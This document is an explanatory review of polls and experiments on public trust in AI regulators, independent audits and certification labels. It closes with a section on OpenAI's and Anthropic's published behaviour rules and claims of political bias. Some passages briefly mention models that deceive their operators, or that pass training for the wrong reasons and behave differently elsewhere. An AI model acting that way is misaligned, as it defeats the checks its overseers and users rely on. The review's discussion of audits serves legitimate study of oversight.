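In a Fox News poll of registered voters released in December 2025, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to developing AI, but they agreed little on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025). Answers to questions about who should regulate AI also depend on the options offered. If a list leaves out independent experts, people who dislike both companies and politicians have few alternatives to choose from.

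In polls, "independent experts" have an advantage over any real auditor, because the phrase describes people who are knowledgeable and free of conflicts without naming anyone. Even so, more than half of the respondents to Anthropic's survey did not say they trusted such experts, and more than half of the respondents to Navigator's did not include them among their three choices.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, describes a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Respondents first rated from one to ten how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Almost half (48%) gave it a ten, and 78% gave it six or more. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as these became more capable. The options, listed in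 random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, even though most respondents thought it was important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

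Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, which is plausible because the list had no "don't know". Their other results fit this reading fairly well. People who attached more importance to American leadership in AI were more likely to choose any of the other options over "none of the above", as you'd expect if "none" attracted people who hadn't thought much about the subject. But some people may have meant that they trust none of these bodies with powerful AI. In Navigator's poll, 17% chose the corresponding answer, which was explicitly about distrust. RAND's figure probably includes both groups, and they would respond differently to an assurance. A person without an opinion might listen to a respected auditor, but a person who distrusts everyone on the list would first need a reason to think the auditor was any different.

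People who wanted more oversight also preferred some overseers to others. RAND's statistical model compares each option with "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and views on China and American leadership constant. Each extra point a respondent gave to the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% and the US government by about 12%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Over five points, the odds for private firms would fall by almost 40%. So the people who care most about safety checks are the hardest for a company to reassure by promising to oversee its own systems. The model did not include party, so it can't show whether people were rejecting the US government as an institution or the administration that had taken office two months earlier.

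In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar mixture of firm and vague opinions (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only 1% of respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

### Party and the change of president

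Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports answers to the same two questions about confidence, asked in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term. The party columns include people who lean towards a party.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
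| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats in their views of companies grew from one point to twelve, but the overall totals barely changed because the parties moved in opposite directions. Republicans had been more sceptical of the government by 16 points, and Democrats are now more sceptical by 13. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure largely unchanged since 2023. Opposite shifts by the two parties may explain that stability too.

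The large changes in AI between the two Pew surveys would not easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. The change of president is the obvious explanation for the shifts in confidence in the government. Most Democrats still wanted more regulation, even though they doubted the government that would have to supply it. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 58% of Republicans.

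In its first wave of the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI. 73% of Democrats said better and 68% of Republicans said worse. Hardly anyone can have based their answer on detailed knowledge of her AI policy. The same survey asked about seven other subjects, from immigration to Venezuela, and the answers were even more partisan on all of them. People seem mostly to have been saying which politician they preferred. Distrust of this kind, based on politics rather than AI policy, would presumably affect how they judged a safety certificate signed by either one.

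Annenberg's two waves suggest that the parties were no longer moving apart. Between the spring and the summer, the share saying the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The rise for the whole sample was only 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The waves can't show the effect of the election, since Trump was president during both.

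The change of president is a less certain explanation for the partisan shifts in trust in the companies. The Harris Poll attributes Democrats' growing scepticism to worries about jobs, the environment and the concentration of wealth, and Republicans' trust partly to the administration's embrace of AI. Its annual survey with Axios ranks the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic had a gap of one point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

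Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Trump administration over the use of its models for surveillance and weapons. If people judge developers partly by their ties to those in power, a company on bad terms with a Republican president should get less of a bonus from Republicans, and apparently it did. But this is only one company, and it differs from OpenAI in other ways. Harris collected about 325 ratings per company, all from people who said they were familiar with it, so each party's average may come from little more than a hundred people. That is enough to take a 12-point gap seriously, but where the survey found a one-point gap, the true gap could easily be several points in either direction. The score also combines six aspects of reputation, and few respondents would have had safety reports in mind.

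Republicans' confidence seems to have passed its peak. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell the most of any political group, from 41% to 35%. Party is clearly not the only thing that affects trust, since the fall was larger still among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question is about businesses in general, so it covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

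Most Republicans in the Demand Progress poll (58%) also distrusted AI companies to put enough priority on safety, as did 78% of Democrats and 75% of independents. The president's endorsement might not help much either. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on AI.

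### Agreement on independent checks

Most of the partisan difference disappears when pollsters ask about outside checks on developers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Verasight found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before release, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. Support for making companies disclose their safety-test results was just as high. The parties were also close on whether the government should be able to block a dangerous system (83% and 80%) and whether it should have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety (53% and 52%).

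The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports similar results from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release. The two groups were five points apart on a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and two points apart on a formal review process. Given a choice between government-led and company-led safety standards, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose government-led standards.

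The widest gaps between Republicans and Democrats in the institute's poll were on questions that mentioned national security or foreign rivals. For example, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported federal testing of the most capable models for national-security risks. Republicans may care more about security, but Democrats who like the idea of testing may also be wary of national-security officials who answer to Trump. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

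This degree of agreement between the parties is less unusual than Verasight suggests by calling it rare. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) surveyed more than 40,000 Americans on 14 topics, including abortion, immigration and AI, and found 106 policies that majorities of both parties supported. Voters often agree about a proposal when they consider it by itself, then divide once parties and politicians have taken sides. That may not have happened yet with AI audits. In October, Navigator found that majorities of both parties favoured more regulation, but support was already 13 points higher among Democrats (74%) than Republicans (61%).

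Still, the agreement is probably real. Quinnipiac found 86% support for its proposal even though the question mentioned slower development as a drawback. The AI Policy Institute usually presented each option alongside its strongest objection. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes overwhelming support in politically competitive areas for a safety test designed by the government, so support holds even when the tester is not independent of politics.

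### Distrust, fear and support for restrictions

People who distrust developers are also more afraid of AI and more willing to restrict it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured these connections in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. They asked whether people trusted AI companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators could control all its versions, then combined the answers into one score for trust in the industry. They measured perceived risk with four statements, such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction".

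People who trusted the industry more tended to perceive less risk (the correlation was −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). To see what trust might contribute to support for restrictions, Bullock and colleagues compared people who were alike in age, politics, trust in government, trust in AI itself and other respects. Those whose trust in the industry was one standard deviation above average, or higher than about five people in six, scored 0.27 standard deviations lower in support for slowing AI development than those with average trust. When the comparison also held perceived risk constant, this difference shrank to 0.14, and the link between trust and support for banning advanced AI disappeared.

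Distrust may make people fear that nobody has the dangers under control, and that fear may make them want restrictions. If so, an assurance they believed would make them less keen on regulation. But the fear may equally have come first, since someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has good reason not to trust the companies building it.

Bullock and colleagues also report that trust in government increases support for restrictions, but in the raw data, people who said they trusted governments as part of the AI system were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). The positive effect, 0.23 standard deviations, came from a broader three-question score and appeared only after the researchers held trust in companies and in AI constant. Two of the three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe without trusting them to do it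 well.

The main reason for the reversal is that the same people tend to trust both governments and companies. Answers to the single question on governments had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in the industry, which is high for survey data. This may be the study's most important finding for alignment assurances. In 2023, at least, many of the people who distrusted companies also distrusted governments, so a developer might not have reassured them by handing the assessment to a public agency.

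### Sponsors, wording and people without opinions

Several of these polls come from organisations with an interest in the results. When Anthropic published its survey, it reminded readers that it had proposed mandatory independent safety testing, an idea its respondents appeared to support. The AI Policy Institute favours stronger oversight of AI, and Demand Progress campaigns for it. Verasight sells surveys and benefits from findings that make news. A sponsor can get the answers it wants by choosing the questions, without falsifying anything.

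Sponsorship doesn't seem to explain the main results, however. Quinnipiac, a university with no obvious stake, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, close to Demand Progress's 70%. It found 86% support for independent standards, close to Verasight's 89%. The AI Policy Institute also tested eight versions of its idea and published them all. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59%, for national-security testing, to 78%, for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, and a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure.

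Support for a proposal can depend as much on the alternative as on the proposal itself. In the same poll, 57% of voters would ban data centres from their area if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules. Only 38% wanted the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

Small differences in wording also affect the level of trust. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of Americans trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust in it to do so. When Pew asked about confidence in the US government instead, 62% lacked confidence in 2024 and 67% in 2026. Some people probably answered the first question about their country and the second about its politicians. The gap of 15 to 20 points between the two questions is larger than most of the differences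 between institutions in these polls, so comparisons across pollsters are unreliable. Pew's comparison between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable because the questions stayed the same.

Polls also differ in how easily people can say they don't know. Verasight's question on disclosing test results had four possible answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and no "not sure" option. When other questions did include an option like that, between 33% and 56% of the same respondents chose it. Some of the 89% who support disclosure must therefore be people who hadn't thought about the idea before and found it hard to object to. They would probably support it again if asked, but they might not mind much if the results were never disclosed.

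Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people in spring and summer, which gives some idea of how settled opinions are. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country in the two waves had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly stable answers. Their reports of how often they used AI, which can really change within four months, were about as consistent (0.66). Opinions on AI are therefore neither random nor fixed, and an unusually vivid scandal or an unusually good audit could presumably still change many of them.

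### Wanting an audit and believing the result

Support for audits does not show that people would believe a favourable one. The suspicious neighbour from the worked example has good reason to want an audit, because he would take a bad result almost as seriously as his trusting neighbour would. Both would tell Verasight that they support independent review, but only the trusting neighbour would be much reassured if the model passed.

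There may be many people like him. Verasight found that 89% want independent review, and Anthropic found that 43% trust independent experts to make decisions about AI. If both figures held for the same population, at least 46% would want independent review without having said that they trust independent experts. The true share could be much lower, because the surveys asked different questions at different times and it's easier to trust experts to run a test than to make decisions. Still, the 89% doesn't measure how many people an audit would satisfy. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, but it didn't ask whose evaluation they would accept.

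A real audit would also come from a named organisation, and a name can make people's reactions political. Verasight's June survey included a small experiment on this, although it concerned ownership rather than safety. Everyone read a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund belonging to the American public. A random half were also told that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. Overall support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, but among Republicans it was 59% without and 48% with. If about a third of the sample was Republican, fewer than 300 Republicans saw each version, and chance alone could produce a difference of nine or ten points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Sanders is also about as partisan a name as Verasight could have chosen. A little-known testing organisation would probably put off far fewer Republicans,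 though that could change if a politician praised it.

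## Experiments on audits and certificates for AI

The most direct experiment on whether AI audits persuade people, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, had 3,002 participants and combined an information treatment with a conjoint design. The researchers found that people reward firms for carrying out audits but value self-audits less than external ones. The public abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't specify whether the reward is greater trust, more willingness to buy or something else. The direction of the results is consistent with studies that Brundage and colleagues cite from several other industries, in which audits made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting alone.

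### Why people discount a developer's own word

For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study for the UK government, Thinks Insight & Strategy had 35 people each join two 90-minute focus groups, a week apart. Participants thought an assurance from the developer alone would not be trustworthy, because the developer wanted to make a profit. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise to do the checking, and they cared about who did it at least as much as how it was done.

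The participants had little interest in the details. In everyday life they judged products by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a symbol of approval. One woman, whom the researchers had classed as a "distrusting data sceptic", said she would not use a website without the padlock symbol. The padlock only means that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent site can have one too. So a distrustful person may still rely on a certificate, and may think it guarantees more than it does.

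A certificate had less effect where the stakes seemed high. Participants didn't need one to unlock a phone with their face, but knowing that someone had checked a self-driving car didn't overcome their worries, and many wanted to see other people use it first. They also found safety checks more reassuring than fairness checks. They could compare safety checks to crash tests for cars, but most struggled to see how a computer could be unfair. Checks for deception may have the same problem, since few people have seen anyone test a product for honesty. The study had only 35 participants, so it is more useful for suggesting reasons for these reactions than for measuring how common those reasons are.

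People may approve of a for-profit outside certifier little more than of a company that certifies itself. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 British adults about eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to reading medical scans. Each person read that one kind of body would certify the systems, always against the same international rules, and rated their approval from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial third party and 4.17 for the company itself.

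The government did significantly better than both the commercial auditor and the company. The auditor and the company differed by only 0.02 points, but with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to half a point. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not have understood what a self-declaration involves, and may have imagined an internal ethics board doing much the same job as an outside firm. People may also dislike anyone making money from certification. If so, a nonprofit reviewer that takes no fee, such as Transluce at OpenAI, has an advantage over an accounting firm.

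The government's lead is notable because Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly for its low trust in government. But the lead was clear only for health and safety uses, not for welfare or finance. Respondents' political orientation did not significantly affect their approval.

In an earlier pilot, 302 people each rated every kind of certifier, and the differences were clearer. People who see the options side by side notice which certifiers are independent. Conjoint experiments also show options side by side, so they may exaggerate how much the auditor's identity matters to someone who reads about a single certificate in the news.

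### Who should write the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran a much larger conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed only in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

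A proposal's goal had the largest effect on people's choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 points.

That small preference appeared only in China (where it was strongest), Germany, Britain and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Some respondents in China may also have been wary of appearing to criticise the government. Across all seven countries, people preferred the government for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace.

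The preference for government was also weaker at the start of the survey. Compared with the first block of questions, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average over all three was only about 3 points, people must have had hardly any preference at first, so it doesn't look like a strong conviction they already held. Perhaps they needed a few rounds to notice the feature or decide what they thought of it.

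Left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would favour government more, but found only limited support for this. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which would not capture distrust of a particular administration. They do not report whether the preference for government differed between Republicans and Democrats.

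Lundgren and Tallberg also compare people with different levels of trust. Those with little confidence in technology companies preferred government authorities more strongly than those with a lot, though even the trusting group leaned slightly towards government. People with more confidence in their government also preferred it more strongly. These results suggest that distrust of companies affects whom people want in charge as well as how they feel about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg call the comparisons exploratory, because they made many and had not planned them as tests.

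The proposals specified who would develop the rules but not who would check whether companies followed them, so the experiment does not show whom people would believe. Someone could want the government to write safety rules but a university laboratory to test the models.

### Certification labels

Experiments on labels come closer to measuring belief. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested a label for "trustworthy AI" in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Only some saw a certification label with an explanation. The second experiment added a version of the label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third also included low-stakes systems, such as one that recommended music.

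Participants then used seven-point scales to rate whether the system was competent and whether it had good intentions and integrity ("MyJob cares about my well-being"). The table shows the increase in average trust compared with a system with no label.

| Participants | Label | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 |
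| 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 |
| 232 (same experiment) | With requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 |
| 846, mostly in Britain, low stakes | With requirements | +0.77 | +0.99 |
| 846 (same experiment), high stakes | With requirements | +0.81 | +0.87 |

These are large effects for a small picture and a paragraph of text. The last two rows deserve the most weight, because de Almeida and colleagues recruited the third sample to represent the British population and the first two through social media and direct messages. The increase in those rows, about 0.8 or 0.9, is still substantial. The difference between high and low stakes was not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the British focus groups, but trust can rise without overcoming a worry, and no participant had a real job application at stake.

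Part of the increase in the third experiment may really be a penalty for having no label. All participants read that some AI systems had received a certificate, and those who saw an unlabelled system read that it had not. In ordinary life, people are rarely told that a product is uncertified. De Almeida and colleagues also found that exposure to a labelled system reduced trust in the competence of an unlabelled one. If some AI developers accept certification, the others could lose credibility without changing anything. That would give them a reason to seek a certificate too, and to prefer one that is easy to get.

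The certifier in the third experiment was close to ideal. Participants read that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. They weren't told how often the foundation rejected systems, which, by the arithmetic of the worked example, is most of what a careful reader would need to know. The experiment shows that people respond to a certificate from a body with good credentials. Participants had no reason to suspect the foundation of working for the company, so the experiment can't show how they would respond if they did.

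Other label experiments have had less success. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) mentions one study in which labels raised trust in AI and another, by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, in which seals generally did not. In the second study, however, trust in the AI system did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The two neighbours in the worked example would produce the same pattern. It might also explain why the two studies had different results, because the average effect depends on how many participants trust the issuer. But the researchers could not assign trust in the issuer at random, and people who trust institutions may be easier to reassure in general.

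Wischnewski and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a label works best when people already find a system moderately trustworthy and does little when they find it very trustworthy or very untrustworthy. Who issued the certificate may make no difference to people who trust the system least.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels showing how accurate and energy-efficient an AI model is. They said that the credibility of the labelling authority affected their trust, but they disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. Practitioners who can run a model and measure its speed need an outside certifier less than the public does. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* is a business website's summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. It reports that both groups preferred independent certifiers and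 that lay users viewed certification more favourably than experts did.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports interviews in which labels could ease people's concerns about privacy and data protection, but concerns about how well a model performed were harder to address. Concerns about alignment are probably also harder to address, because they are about how a model behaves, often in situations that nobody has tried yet.

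A certificate may also backfire if the system then fails. OwnYourAI describes research in which unreliable performance reduced trust more when the system was certified, because people had expected more of it. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the mechanism is plausible. A certified system's failure is also evidence against the certifier, so it should reduce trust in the certifier's other certificates.

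### Companies caught in a false claim

The closest experiment on how people judge a company that has misled them concerns whether the company uses AI at all. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the scenario, they fell ill months later and the insurance covered less than they had expected. They then learned whether the company had used AI to calculate their coverage. The table gives their average attitude to the company, where 7 is the most favourable.

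| | It had used AI | It had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| It claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found that, among companies that claimed not to use AI, the one that lied scored 1.27 points lower than the honest one. Among those that claimed to use it, lying made no significant difference. They conclude that people punish a company for falsely denying that it uses AI but tolerate a false claim to use it. Feelings of betrayal followed the same pattern and appeared to explain the difference in scores. People may expect some exaggeration in advertising but suspect a worse motive when a company hides its use of AI.

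However, comparing the cells in each column, which holds the company's conduct constant, shows that the boast lowered the score more than the denial did. Of the two companies that had not used AI, the one that boasted of using it scored 0.95 lower than the honest one. Of the two that had used it, the one that denied it scored only 0.37 lower, a difference barely larger than chance would produce. The column and row comparisons differ because people also seem to dislike insurers that let AI calculate their coverage. The two companies in each row made the same claim but did different things, so the gap between them mixes a reaction to the lie with a reaction to the AI.

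It is uncertain how far this applies to safety claims. A developer that conceals a dangerous fault resembles the insurer that concealed its AI, because customers would object to the hidden fact. A developer that exaggerates the size of its safety team is more like the boaster, and people may forgive it more easily, though they might not if they had relied on the team to protect them. The experiment also left out the hardest stage of a real case, when the public has to decide whom to believe. Its participants learned the truth as a plain fact, and almost all remembered it correctly afterwards. When a journalist or auditor contradicts a developer, the developer usually disputes their account.

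### Support for verification at a price

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a national survey designed to test whether people support outside checks on AI only because they give up nothing by agreeing. Fathom first asked Americans how important they found twenty principles for a good future with AI, then repeated each principle with a drawback attached, and finally made people choose between conflicting principles. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, so it has an interest in finding that support is solid.

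Support barely changed when Fathom mentioned drawbacks. Trust and verification remained important to 86% of respondents "even if it slows innovation", and accountability for harm to 87%, even if it created liability risks for companies. Fathom reports that these margins held across party lines.

This is a fairly gentle test. Liability is a cost to companies, which many respondents would not mind, and slower innovation is a vague loss that everybody shares. Nobody had to accept a higher price or wait a year for a better medical tool. Respondents who had just called something important may also not have wanted to contradict themselves a few questions later. Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation. When two proposals differed in their goal, the one for safety won roughly 60% of the time, which is still a majority but well below 86%.

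Fathom's results were also closer when its questions forced a choice, especially one involving American leadership. When the question involved no trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, until the risks were better understood. But when respondents had to choose between international coordination and the United States keeping full control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Republicans were the only group to prefer control.

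Fathom also asked whom people trusted to govern AI. Independent experts came first with 71%, as they do in most polls, but technology companies came second with 61%, ahead of federal agencies (51%) and elected officials (37%). In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. A gap this large must come largely from differences between the questions. The gap also suggests that Fathom did not word its question to make companies look bad, although the top ranking of experts suits its case for giving them a larger role.

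### What invented companies leave out

Most of these experiments describe hypothetical companies, certifiers or rules. Participants therefore can't rely on their existing opinions of OpenAI or the president, which helps researchers isolate the effect of the audit. But political distrust depends on such associations, and people may judge a real auditor by its donors, former employers or a chief executive's past endorsement of a candidate.

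Forced choices also hide outright disbelief. A respondent who trusts neither of two audited companies still has to pick one, and her answer counts in favour of whichever audit she finds less bad. Researchers can avoid this problem by also asking for ratings, as Lundgren and Tallberg did.

It's also unclear how carefully people choose. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents picked the first of the two proposals on the screen 56% of the time. Being listed first helped a proposal about as much as aiming at safety did. The order was random, so this doesn't distort the averages, but it suggests that many choices were casual. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably made the measured effects smaller.

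A real audit may have mixed results, but none of these experiments describes an audit that found three problems and judged two of them minor. Most tell people who does the checking or that a system has passed. In experiments on American elections, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues found that an audit's findings affected voters' confidence much less than how the audit was conducted, unless the errors were exceptionally large (*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*). Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true for AI.

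None of the experiments with published results measured belief in an alignment claim. They measured approval of a certifier, preferences between regulations, attitudes to an insurer, and trust in an imaginary recruitment system called MyJob. The last of these is the closest, but someone can think a system competent and well-meaning without having a view on whether it would deceive its operators. Researchers could measure belief directly by showing people a developer's statement that its model does not deceive users and asking how likely it is to be true, with and without an external audit.

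The published results also don't show whether an audit or a label works differently on people who distrust AI developers. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people by their trust in technology companies, but on the question of who should write the rules. The study of seals compared people by their trust in the issuer. An average increase of 0.8 points could mean that everyone became somewhat more trusting, or that trusting people gained 1.6 points and distrustful people nothing.

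A moderately large study could test whether certificates raise trust less among people who distrust developers. Suppose a certificate raised trust by 0.8 points among people who trust developers and by 0.4 among people who don't. If answers varied as much as they did in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, researchers would need about 1,200 participants, half of them distrustful, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than any of the label experiments had, but well under half the number in the audit experiment presented in 2026.

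## Published rules of model behaviour and accusations of political bias

Real AI developers have political reputations, unlike the invented companies in most experiments on audits. Some also publish rules for how their models should handle politics, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In these documents, both companies promise to make their models fair to people of all political sides. People can partly judge this assurance by the chatbot's answers, but many also judge it by their opinion of the people who wrote it.

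### What the documents ask of a model

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's rules around five values, including honesty, human agency and faithfulness to what people intend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The older, more detailed rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI means by objectivity.

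In that older version, OpenAI (2025) told the model never to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by refusing to discuss a controversial subject. If a user asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model was supposed to present the strongest arguments on each side, giving each position attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence is. Some moral questions were exceptions. If a user asked whether slavery should be legal, the model was supposed to answer plainly that slavery is wrong.

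Objectivity was also only a default. A business building a product on the model could tell it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI conceded that users might not know the business had done so.

According to a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic wants people of all political views to regard Claude as fair, and to be right about that. A model that only looked fair would not meet this standard. By default, Claude is not supposed to volunteer opinions on heated political issues, much as a doctor or bank clerk would not.

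OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules differ in how easily outsiders can use them to test the companies' models. OpenAI pairs many of its rules with examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons because it wants Claude to apply broad principles to new situations instead of following rules mechanically, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). This approach may improve Claude's judgement, but it leaves outsiders with fewer definite predictions to check.

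### What publication lets a reader check

Published rules help users tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or company policy. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to write an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. Without the Model Spec, a user might conclude that OpenAI had taken a side on housing. She can instead check the 2025 version, which uses this request as an example and classes a refusal as a violation. Anthropic's customers can likewise compare an answer with the constitution and send the company feedback, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out.

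Researchers can do the same on a larger scale without the company's permission. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, gave them to 16 models and used language models to grade the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. It scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. The study shows that outsiders can find gaps between a company's rules and its models' behaviour, although all the models tested are now old and the grading models may have a political slant of their own.

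OpenAI admits that its models don't always behave as its published rules describe. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the spec usually describes behaviour the company expects to reach within about three months, so the models can lag behind the text. Training can also teach a model something nobody intended, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. So a company may have meant a published rule sincerely even if its model breaks it, but the violation still shows that the rule is a poor guide to how the model behaves.

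Users can't verify some of the promises. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages (instructions that the user normally doesn't see) to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But the 2025 rules required the model to keep such messages private by default, and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions existed. OpenAI had practical reasons for this, since some instructions contain dangerous information. Still, a user who suspects a hidden political instruction can't settle the matter by asking the chatbot.

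A comment quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also warns that unless a company commits to publishing its full rules in future, it could start keeping the real ones secret without breaking any promise. The comment adds that a company might use a more powerful model internally, under rules the public has never seen. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that Anthropic did not specify who has to approve changes to its constitution.

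### Reading the rules as evidence of bias

Publishing the rules can also strengthen the suspicion that a company is biased. OpenAI's 2025 text gave extra weight to views supported by "reliable sources". A conservative who thinks universities and newspapers lean left may conclude that the phrase builds that bias into the model. A progressive may object to the principle of neutrality itself, which OpenAI warned might be controversial because it could leave the model neutral on things some people find morally wrong.

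Worked examples are especially likely to provoke accusations of political bias. In one, a user asked whether it was OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approved a cheerful yes and rejected an answer that called for critical reflection and for amplifying "voices from underrepresented groups". Some readers might think the company was correcting an irritating habit, and others that it was giving in to the right. Someone already convinced that ChatGPT was left-wing could take the rejected answer as an admission that it was.

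A promise of neutrality should hardly change anyone's mind about a company, because a fair company and a biased one would both make it. Specific examples are more informative because the two companies might choose different ones, and a reader can have good reason to become more suspicious after seeing them. But the reader's reasoning is faulty if she would have drawn the same conclusion from the opposite examples, or from a refusal to publish any.

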